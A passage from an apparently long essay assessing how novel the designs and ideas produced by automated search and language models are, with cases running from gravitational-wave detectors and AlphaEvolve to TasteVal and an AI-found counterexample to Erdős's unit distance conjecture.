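Krenn and colleagues first optimised more than 50 settings of Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO design, so that any design that beat it had to have a better arrangement rather than better settings. They describe 50 such designs, although their breakdown adds up to 59. The best were 2.2 to 5.3 times as sensitive as the optimised Voyager, depending on the type of signal. These figures leave out thermal noise, and no one has built any of the detectors.

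Rana Adhikari, who had helped to optimise LIGO, told Quanta Magazine (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*) that the first outputs "looked like alien things". The team took months to understand one design, which sent light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. The ring probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if its builders had known of the method.

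That design is a new combination with a precedent that its reviewers had overlooked. Another design, for detecting supernovae, is closer to a modified component. It uses an "optical spring", in which the pressure of light on a mirror strengthens the signal. Physicists had already used this effect in LIGO's layout, and Krenn and colleagues call their version a new generalisation of it.

They explain three designs in detail. For one, they had to accept half the sensitivity to get a layout simple enough to explain. Hanks writes in The Debrief that many of the tricks in the others remain baffling. Klimesch and Krenn argue in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* that people will need new analysis tools to understand such designs.

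The search is getting faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulator with a neural network and within hours found better designs than the earlier method found in five days. If explaining each design still takes months, most will never be explained. The program in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) instead searches within limits that people set, which may make its designs easier to understand.

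Krenn's group has also used search to design a smaller experiment that other physicists have built. The goal was to entangle two photons, or particles of light, that had never interacted, linking them so that measuring one seems to fix the result for the other. Anton Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed a way to do this in 1993. The program's layout looked nothing like theirs, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he had been "convinced that it must be wrong". It was in fact simpler than Zeilinger's and used an idea from a separate field, the study of interference among several photons. A mathematical analysis confirmed that the design should work, and in December 2024 a team in Nanjing showed that it did. The combination was new, but a specialist in multiphoton interference might have recognised the source of the idea.

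### Patents that a program reinvented

John Koza's work provides many cases of rediscovery. Since the 1980s he has developed genetic programming, which applies evolutionary search to computer programs, including programs that give instructions for building a circuit or a lens. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results by various groups that matched or beat human work. The list covers only successes, so it gives no failure rate.

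One run searched for a filter design that lets low frequencies through. It started from random circuits, the best of which had a single useful part, a capacitor. The final circuit was a ladder with seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor. This design was already known, and it infringed a patent that George Campbell obtained in 1917.

Patents are useful for judging novelty because their claims already state which features define the invention, so a later critic can't make a design look more familiar by dividing it into smaller parts. Koza compares designs produced by genetic programming with the patented inventions they correspond to, six electrical circuits and six lens systems. Only one design in each group infringed its patent. Some of the other ten used the same scientific principle in a different structure, while others did not resemble the patented invention at all.

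Koza suggests that most engineering problems have many solutions and that the program is not biased toward the one people chose. The filter may have been a problem with fewer good solutions. MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents* (2001) reported that until recently his method had reproduced only inventions patented between 1917 and 1974. The twelve later comparisons include seven patents from 2000 or 2001, so newer and more complicated problems may allow more unfamiliar solutions.

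The designs were mostly readable even when they were new. The programs used the same parts and notation as engineers in each field, and Koza notes that this makes the results easier to understand and trust.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to vary computer code. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to rewrite some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. The user also provides a description of the problem and a first program, typically a naive solution, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026).

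AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and also works for complex numbers.

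Mathematicians soon pointed out that people had reached 48 before. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd had used the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so it needs two multiplications of the first kind on the right, or 32 for all the entries. Each subtracted product depends on only one of the two matrices, so these products can be worked out once for each row and column. That takes another 16 multiplications, for a total of 48. In 1970 Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

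But Winograd's identity holds only if x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices, so it can't be used on blocks. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods both work on blocks, which makes them useful for large matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows, applying AlphaEvolve's method five times takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Winograd's method is therefore a precedent for using 48 multiplications, but not for doing so with a method that works on blocks.

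AlphaEvolve's method is a modified component because it is the same general kind of list as Strassen's, with different products and sums. Anyone can verify it by multiplying out the algebra, but this doesn't explain why 48 products are enough. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon found a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

The language model improved a standard optimisation program, which then searched for the numbers that define the 48 products. The model's changes to the program involved ordinary tools of numerical optimisation, and the new part of the result came from the program's search.

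Most of AlphaEvolve's other results are less surprising. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* tested it on 67 mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compiler-generated code, where it improves methods that people already use. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to code that computes on encrypted data, again starting from a human example and expert instructions. These results probably fall between known plans with better settings and known plans with modified components.

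Other groups have since built similar systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. If separate systems keep reaching the same scores, many different searches could probably have found the answers, although the developers of the later systems already knew what score to aim for.

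People still do much of the work of defining these problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* found that experts spent months discovering constraints they had forgotten to state and adjusting the rewards before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

### When search leaves human practice

Unfamiliar designs seem most common when a program arranges small parts and has an exact score for its designs, and least common when it starts from a method people wrote.

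| Result | What the search changed | Starting point | Level of novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Settings of chip cells | Random | New component |
| ST5 antennas | Shape of a wire | No human design | Modified component |
| Princeton chip layouts | Pattern of metal | No template | Modified component |
| Detector designs | Mirrors, lasers and distances | Mostly random | New combination, some modified components |
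| Koza's circuits and lenses | Standard parts | Random | Known plan to new combination |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Optimisation code, then numbers | Human-written program | Modified component |
| AlphaEvolve's applied work | Code | Human-written program | Known plan or modified component |

Koza's filter is an exception. The search started from random arrangements of small parts and used an exact score, yet it arrived at a design from 1917. AlphaZero likewise started from random play and learned values for the chess pieces close to those in beginners' books. A search with small parts and an exact score can depart from human practice, but it will arrive at a known design if that design is one of the few that work well.

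The evidence for the pattern is also thin. Researchers publish surprising designs more readily than dull ones, and the cases differ in many ways besides their starting points. In a better test, researchers would run the same search on the same problem twice, starting once from random parts and once from the best human design, and engineers would grade the results without knowing which was which.

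Thompson's program also differed from most of the others by testing its circuits on a real chip, so they could exploit any effect the chip had, including ones that no engineer had modelled. Urania scored its detectors in a simulator, which contains only physics that people already understand. A design that succeeds there must work through known principles, even if it takes months to find out which. A planner that experiments on the real world is therefore more likely than one that relies on a simulator to produce a plan that nobody can explain.

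A simulator creates a different problem, because a program can exploit whatever its score leaves out. When Krenn and colleagues scored detectors at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs that were sensitive at exactly those frequencies and poor in between. The simplified designs also had unacceptable thermal noise, which the score did not include, so the team had to optimise them again with a minimum distance of five metres between parts instead of ten centimetres. A reviewer could have found both faults without understanding the designs, by listing what the score did not measure and testing for it.

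## Controlled experiments on the novelty of language models' ideas

Automated searches that began with human-written programs mostly stayed close to human practice. Language models begin with much more human material, because they first learn to predict text that people wrote. If the starting point matters as much as those cases suggest, a planner built on a language model should mostly produce known plans and new combinations of them, unless later training changes this.

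### What training on results adds

A base model is a model that has been trained only to predict text. Developers often train it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the program scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

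In a common version of the method, an answer's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. It therefore learns least from the problems that most need a new approach.

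Training might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model use its old ones more reliably. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. Researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

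1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The result is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct answer.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and after training it solves A in 90% and B in none. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

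Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. The table gives one model's results over the course of training. The model has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was tested on 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

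| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In one set of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

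When a base model gets hundreds of attempts, lucky guesses could make it look better than it is. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On one benchmark, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

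They conclude that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can reason out. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. The limit also depends on how many attempts a researcher allows. They acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct answer, so they rely on base models' results within 1,024 attempts.

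Their explanation is that language offers far more possible moves than Go. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random play and still win some games, but a language model that began with random words would almost never earn a reward. Training on human text solves this by making sensible answers likely. It also makes unfamiliar approaches unlikely, so the model rarely tries them and has few chances to be rewarded for them.

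Even if this is right about single problems, it limits plans less than it seems to. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the base model gets each of them right 10% of the time. It will complete the plan about once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will succeed in about 35% of attempts. The base model could already produce each step, but in practice nobody could have obtained the whole plan from it. Making familiar skills more reliable could therefore produce many new combinations, although it would not by itself produce a new component.

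### Whether models learn to combine skills

This argument holds only if a model can combine skills in arrangements it has not practised. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, a player can reach 10 as (2 + 3) × (7 − 5) or as 2 × (3 + (7 − 5)). The first solution multiplies the results of two separate calculations, while the second nests one calculation inside the next.

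After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used arrangements they had not seen, which suggests they were reusing smaller sums as components. They learned balanced arrangements before deeply nested ones and remained unreliable when most of the computation was on the right-hand side of the expression. Park and colleagues argue that pass@k hides this kind of learning because it records only whether a model reached the answer, not how it built the answer.

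Models get better at combining skills when they are trained on problems that require it. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. It trained models on these pairs, then tested them on chains of three problems. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, solved 69% of the chains, compared with 40% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning. The largest, with 30 billion, solved 78%, compared with 58%.

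Models do worse without such practice. *OMEGA* (2025) is a set of mathematics problems based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. Models that trained on separate skills often scored above 69% on each skill but improved much less on problems that combined two of them. For instance, training on greatest common divisors and on the roots of polynomials did not improve results on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new kind of strategy.

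The results of *OMEGA* and *Composition-RL* are compatible, since *OMEGA* trained models on separate skills and *Composition-RL* trained them on skills already combined. Both suggest that training can extend the range of combinations a model can make. *OMEGA*'s near-zero scores on new strategies are the best evidence in this group for a limit on novelty, although people already knew the strategies it tested for. A model that fails to find a known strategy will presumably find it even harder to invent one that nobody knows.

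Other researchers report that longer training can overcome the limit. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, describes a model that kept improving through unusually long reinforcement learning and solved some kinds of problem that its base model did not solve in any attempt.

The dispute was still open in 2026, though newer results help to explain it. Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by half a percentage point, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' results. They then tried a different method, which they repeated for three rounds. In each round, they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem to find those it could rarely or never solve. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to 20 of these, and the student model was trained on them before returning to reinforcement learning. After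 the third round, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than that of the base models.

A few good examples can therefore move the limit. Yue and colleagues saw the same effect in a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions. But the examples came from a teacher that could already solve the problems, so the approaches were new only to the student. A planner at the edge of human knowledge has no such teacher, so it has to get its first success from a lucky attempt, a wider search or an experiment.

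These results come mostly from small models answering short questions with known answers, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems, which train for longer and can use tools. Yue and colleagues suggest that models might find new approaches if they could act repeatedly in an environment and learn from what happened.

### Ideas before and after anyone carries them out

Research ideas resemble plans more than mathematics answers do, but nobody can check an idea with a simple program. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), therefore asked people to judge. They recruited more than 100 language technology researchers, some to write ideas and others to review a mixture of human and AI ideas without knowing the source of each. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones.

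The AI ideas lost this lead once people tried them. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues had researchers carry out human and AI ideas and write up the results, which new reviewers then scored. Scores for the AI ideas fell further than scores for the human ones, on novelty and on other measures. One possible reason is that readers of a short proposal can imagine something more original than the finished work. A high novelty rating for a proposal is therefore weak evidence that the plan lacks a precedent, especially if the reviewer has only read a summary.

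Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured how much AI ideas differed from earlier work instead of using ratings. They used five language models in five set-ups, including a single request and systems in which several AI agents criticised one another's proposals. In each run, they gave the system five related papers and asked for a novel idea. Most set-ups could also search a large database for other papers. The experiment produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power.

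Tang and Yang turned each idea and each paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. On average, AI ideas were a distance of 0.322 from the centre of their five starting papers, while later human papers that cited at least one of the five were 0.410 away. AI ideas from the same research area were also closer to one another (0.554) than human papers were (0.599).

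The way Tang and Yang chose the human papers may explain some of their distance from the starting papers. A human paper can cite another in passing and be about something else, whereas the AI systems had to build on all five starting papers. The AI systems' distance also depended on their instructions and set-up. Models that answered a single request stayed closest to their starting papers, at 0.265. Several agents told to produce something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before" reached 0.382, close to the human figure.

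Only 10.5% of the AI ideas had a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. The systems seem to keep the given problem and generate new ways to solve it. There were many more new questions in sociology and business than in physics or engineering.

Both percentages come from comparing each idea with only five papers. A method that those papers don't mention may be decades old, so the 90.4% includes many methods with precedents elsewhere. The 10.5% is more informative, because a question that appears in the starting papers is not new. But without a matching figure for human papers, it doesn't show that people ask new questions more often. Four of the five models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, produced a narrower range of ideas than any of the others.

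Tang and Yang also checked which ideas anticipated the next year's research. AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common keywords, compared with 36.5% for later human papers. This measures how well the ideas followed the direction of a field, so an idea that nobody else would have for ten years would score badly.

### TasteVal and the missing inventions

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested what a model does when it has to get results, which neither ratings nor distances show. They chose AI research, where a planner can run an experiment, see a score and try again. They created eight tasks, such as training a language model or choosing the data for one, and kept the details secret so that models could not learn the answers in advance.

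The model under test acts as a researcher. It describes each experiment in words, a second AI system writes and runs the code, and the researcher reads a report and chooses what to try next. The second system is the same for every model tested, so differences in the results should come from the experiments the models choose and the conclusions they draw. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, or after 120 hours in all.

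For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same AI programmer, and at least two attempted each task. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Their main measure is a multiplier: the computing that the best human attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing that the contestant needed. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

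The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. The figure is partly indirect, since Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and converted the result into human terms. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert.

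The final results were much closer together. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best human attempt scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. So its main advantage was reaching expert results sooner and at lower cost, as people who expect faster recombination would predict.

Jaffe and Sherburn then classified the novelty of 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. Their four classes closely match the four levels of novelty.

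| TasteVal class | Level of novelty | Human submissions | AI submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Known plan | 20% | Most of those below half the expert's efficiency |
| Composed | New combination | 72% | Most of those above half the expert's efficiency |
| Modified | Modified component | 8% | Rare before GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Invented | New component | None | None |

They also classified about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including failed ones, and again found no invented component. The models could submit anything that worked within the rules, and nobody rewarded them for staying close to the literature.

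The human experts invented nothing either, so TasteVal doesn't show that people have a creative ability that models lack. If anything, the experts and the best models worked the same way, combining published methods and occasionally modifying one. The 8% of modified components in the 24 human runs amounts to about two submissions, too few to compare usefully with any particular model.

A sample of 540 could also easily miss new components if models invent them as rarely as people do. At a rate of one in 500, the upper limit for new codes in US patents since 1900, 540 independent submissions would contain no new components about a third of the time. Including the other 1,600 experiments would lower that chance to about 1.4%, but many of them were variations on one another and some had failed. The comparison is also only a rough guide because patents and experiments are different units.

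Fable 5.0, another Anthropic model, did the classifying, with up to 100 steps to search the web and judge each submission. Jaffe and Sherburn report no comparison of its judgements with those of human experts. If it had overlooked relevant papers, it would have labelled some old components as invented, but it labelled none that way, so poor searching can't explain the result. It may instead have counted methods that were only loosely similar as precedents. Outsiders can't easily check this because the tasks are secret.

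The short budget also favours known methods. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in a typical run. A new kind of network or training method often needs months of fixes before it beats a familiar, already refined one, so a researcher with 40 hours of computing has good reason not to try one. The tasks have quick and reliable scores, which should make it easier to depart from precedent, but only with ideas that work almost immediately.

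Submissions became more novel as models improved. Runs that reached less than half the expert's efficiency mostly used known recipes with new settings, while better runs mostly used new combinations. At most one in 30 submissions used modified components for any model before GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, but such submissions have become more common since. People who expect unprecedented plans predicted this kind of shift. It has not yet produced new components, and it is too recent to show whether it will continue.

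TasteVal also does not confirm that wide reading helps a machine combine methods from distant fields. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the strongest submissions contained no surprising borrowing between such fields. The models did well by adapting methods from within AI research.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Errors were measured relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation in training kept the lowest achievable error at about 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors. Their predictions were not accurate enough to replace experiments, but the models could use them to skip some of the worst ones.

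Models did worse when they had to work out what counted as success. Jaffe and Sherburn tested two models on four tasks, withholding the scoring method and giving only a general description of the goal. The models' efficiency fell to 49% and 40% of its usual level, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Most plans outside the laboratory have no exact score, so the main TasteVal results probably overstate how well the same models would plan in practice.

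### Ideas that researchers would be unlikely to propose

Models may repeat familiar ideas because they lack information about which ideas are familiar. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to build this information into the search for new ideas. They looked for ideas that fit together well but that no existing group of researchers would be likely to have.

They used an AI system to break 16,068 papers on language models into short statements of method, then grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". Each atom is a reusable technique or mechanism, so it is close to what a component means here. Two further models scored combinations of atoms:

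- A coherence model learned which atoms appear together in papers. It gives a high score to a combination that looks like a plausible paper.
- An availability model learned which atoms belong together in one researcher's work. It compares a combination with the past work of 39,791 authors and gives a high score if several of them are close to it.

Artiles and colleagues scored all 3.35 million sets of three atoms. They ranked the sets by a weighted average of coherence and unavailability, then asked a language model to turn the top 300 into short research proposals.

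To test the method, they rebuilt everything using papers published before 2025 and listed the 10,000 most promising of about 1.14 million combinations. They then checked how many of the 2,424 combinations found in papers from 2025 were on the list. Some of these were strictly new, meaning no earlier paper in the collection contained all three atoms.

| Weight on unavailability | 2025 combinations on the list | Strictly new ones |
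|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 21 | 12 |
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |

The 762 combinations are 36 times as many as chance would produce, but 733 of them had already appeared in an earlier paper. At best, the list recovered 40 strictly new combinations, about three times as many as chance would produce, and missed the other 1,371. With a weight of 0.9, it recovered no new ones. The method can therefore predict new combinations a little better than chance, but much less well than it predicts the reuse of old ones.

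This test is poorly suited to the method's purpose, as Artiles and colleagues partly acknowledge. If the method finds ideas that no research group is likely to have, few of them should appear in papers a year later. A combination that does not appear may be a good idea nobody has had yet or a bad one nobody would want.

The method did produce more varied ideas than language models working alone. Artiles and colleagues estimated that its set of 300 ideas was equivalent to 225 distinct ones. Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, produced the equivalent of 57 distinct ideas when it answered 300 separate requests, but 198 when it wrote all 300 ideas at once and could see what it had already proposed. Much of the repetition in AI ideas may come from asking for them one at a time.

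There is less evidence on the quality of the ideas. Ten paid reviewers with postgraduate degrees each rated one idea per method, without knowing its source. The new method and Claude tied at 4.03, while random combinations scored 3.75 and ideas from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.68. Random combinations probably scored this well because the language model that writes up the proposals makes almost any three atoms sound reasonable.

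The random combinations did much worse once an automated research system had run experiments on the same 40 ideas. An AI judge compared the resulting reports in pairs, and Artiles and colleagues converted its choices into an average rank between 0 and 1. The new method ranked first with 0.63, Claude was next with 0.57, and random combinations were last with 0.30. As in the follow-up by Si and colleagues, carrying out the ideas exposed differences that reviewers had largely missed in the proposals. In a separate check, the AI judge had agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on only 58%.

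Carrying out an idea could also make it more ordinary. Two of Claude's ten ideas were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, but eight of its ten final reports were, because the research system had gradually revised the ideas towards this popular subject. None of the ten reports from the new method was about interpretability.

The paper discloses that two of its senior contributors founded a company that sells research-discovery tools. It also states that the system can only recombine concepts already in the literature. The system's "alien" ideas are therefore new combinations by design, and a specialist should be able to recognise all three atoms in each. Researchers might find such an idea easy to understand even if they would never have proposed it.

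The availability model also cannot distinguish combinations that researchers never thought of from those they considered and rejected as unethical or dangerous. In fields where research could help someone build a weapon, a search for neglected combinations might turn up ones that people had avoided on purpose. Artiles and colleagues recommend a separate safety analysis before anyone uses the method in such fields.

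## Proofs and counterexamples found by AI systems since 2025

Experts can judge what is new in an AI system's work more exactly in mathematics than in most fields. Mathematicians name their theorems, publish their methods and argue in print about who had an idea first. They can also check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. In this field, a component is most naturally a theorem, construction or technique that specialists cite by name.

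### Answers that were already in print

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes for many of them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began listing them on a website, which hobbyists and AI companies later used as an informal benchmark. A problem marked "open" there might be unsolved, or it might have a forgotten solution.

In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson 2025) pointed out that the model had only found existing answers online. Two months later Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used AI to produce a proof for Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. They believed this was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem on its own. According to Quanta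 Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user replied within hours that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper.

In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. They had noticed that the model made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their requests to make problems sound easier. In May they published a solution, with Terence Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and others, to Problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which none divides another.

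In January a team led by Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini model to evaluate 700 problems marked open on the list. The team reported new solutions to four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so more than two thirds of the answers already had an exact precedent. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved nine of 353 open problems, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The success rates were 0.6% in January and 2.5% in May, but they are not directly comparable because the May team used only problems already written in formal logic.

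On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved a problem that Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, believes every mathematician in the field had thought about. A solution to such a problem is better evidence of how far a system can go beyond people than a new proof of an obscure one, which perhaps nobody had tried very hard to solve.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a row gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n.

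Erdős did better by picking a longer distance that occurs in many directions in the grid, then shrinking the grid until that distance equalled one. For example, if the points have whole-number coordinates, every point far enough from the grid's edge has 16 others at a distance of √65. This is because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum still works after swapping the two numbers or changing their signs.

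| Squared distance | Prime factors | Directions | Pairs per point in a very large grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 65 | 5, 13 | 16 | 8 |
| 1,105 | 5, 13, 17 | 32 | 16 |
| 32,045 | 5, 13, 17, 29 | 64 | 32 |

Each new prime doubles the number of directions. But the primes get larger, so the grid has to grow by a larger factor each time to fit the distance. Erdős's grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same holds for every arrangement. An upper bound of roughly n^(4/3), proved in 1984, did not rule out arrangements with more pairs than his conjecture allows.

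OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number.

The counterexample starts from the old idea of treating the point (a, b) in Erdős's grid as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, a + bi is called a Gaussian integer. Some ordinary primes split into two Gaussian integer factors. For example, 5 is (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 is (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives a point at squared distance 65 from the origin, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each prime has two factors to choose from, which explains the doubling in the table.

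Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system of numbers that mathematicians build by adding the roots of a polynomial equation to the ordinary fractions. A field's degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for a + bi. OpenAI's model used fields of higher and higher degree. Nine mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, simplified its proof, which in their version works roughly as follows:

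1. Take a suitable field of degree 2f. Each of its numbers has f coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in a plane.
2. Choose one ordinary prime, such as 101, that splits as far as possible in this field. Among the Gaussian integers 101 splits into one pair of factors, which gives one choice. In the larger field it splits into f pairs, which gives f choices and at least 2^f combinations.
3. Use these combinations to build a large set of numbers that have length one in every coordinate and share a limited denominator.
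4. Collect the field's numbers with that denominator whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of a chosen centre. Plot only one coordinate of each number. If two of the numbers differ by a number from step 3, their plotted points are exactly one unit apart.
5. Repeat with larger and larger f.

The number of points and the number of partners per point now both grow exponentially with f. If there are n = Aᶠ points and each has about Bᶠ partners, the number of pairs is about n^(1 + log B / log A). The exponent does not depend on f. If A were a million and B were 2, for example, it would be about 1.05.

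Two effects could cancel this gain. Factorisation in a number field is usually not unique, which reduces the number of usable combinations, and the field's numbers may be too thinly spread. Both effects stay small enough if the fields come from an infinite class field tower, a sequence of ever larger fields. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s that such towers exist.

The simplified proof increases the exponent by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, refined the argument to increase it by 0.014. Even then, ignoring constants, the extra factor doesn't reach two until there are about 3 × 10²¹ points.

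### What was new in the counterexample

Almost every component of the proof was already in the literature. Number theorists had built class field towers with the required splitting primes, including towers with infinitely many such primes. They had also used grids from such towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres in high dimensions. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument with small primes for a different purpose.

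The main new step was to let the degree grow in a problem about the plane. High-dimensional grids are a natural choice for codes and sphere packings, which are themselves high-dimensional, but there was no obvious reason to try them for points in the plane. The counterexample is therefore a new combination, built around a modified version of Erdős's grid.

Sawin explained why an expert could have come close and then given up. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick another number field, keep it fixed and take more and more of its points, but this gives exactly Erdős's old bound whatever the field. Someone who tried several fields would have concluded that the choice made no difference, and would have had no reason to try a sequence of them.

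Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked briefly for a counterexample using number fields. He had considered increasing the degree, but called it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. It requires choosing the size of the primes, the size of the window and how far the primes should split, and each choice affects the others. He suggested that AI systems may have an advantage because they can work on such constructions for longer without getting overwhelmed.

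Bloom listed four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet to find the counterexample:

- spending significant time on the problem at all;
- seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it;
- believing that other number fields were worth a long exploration;
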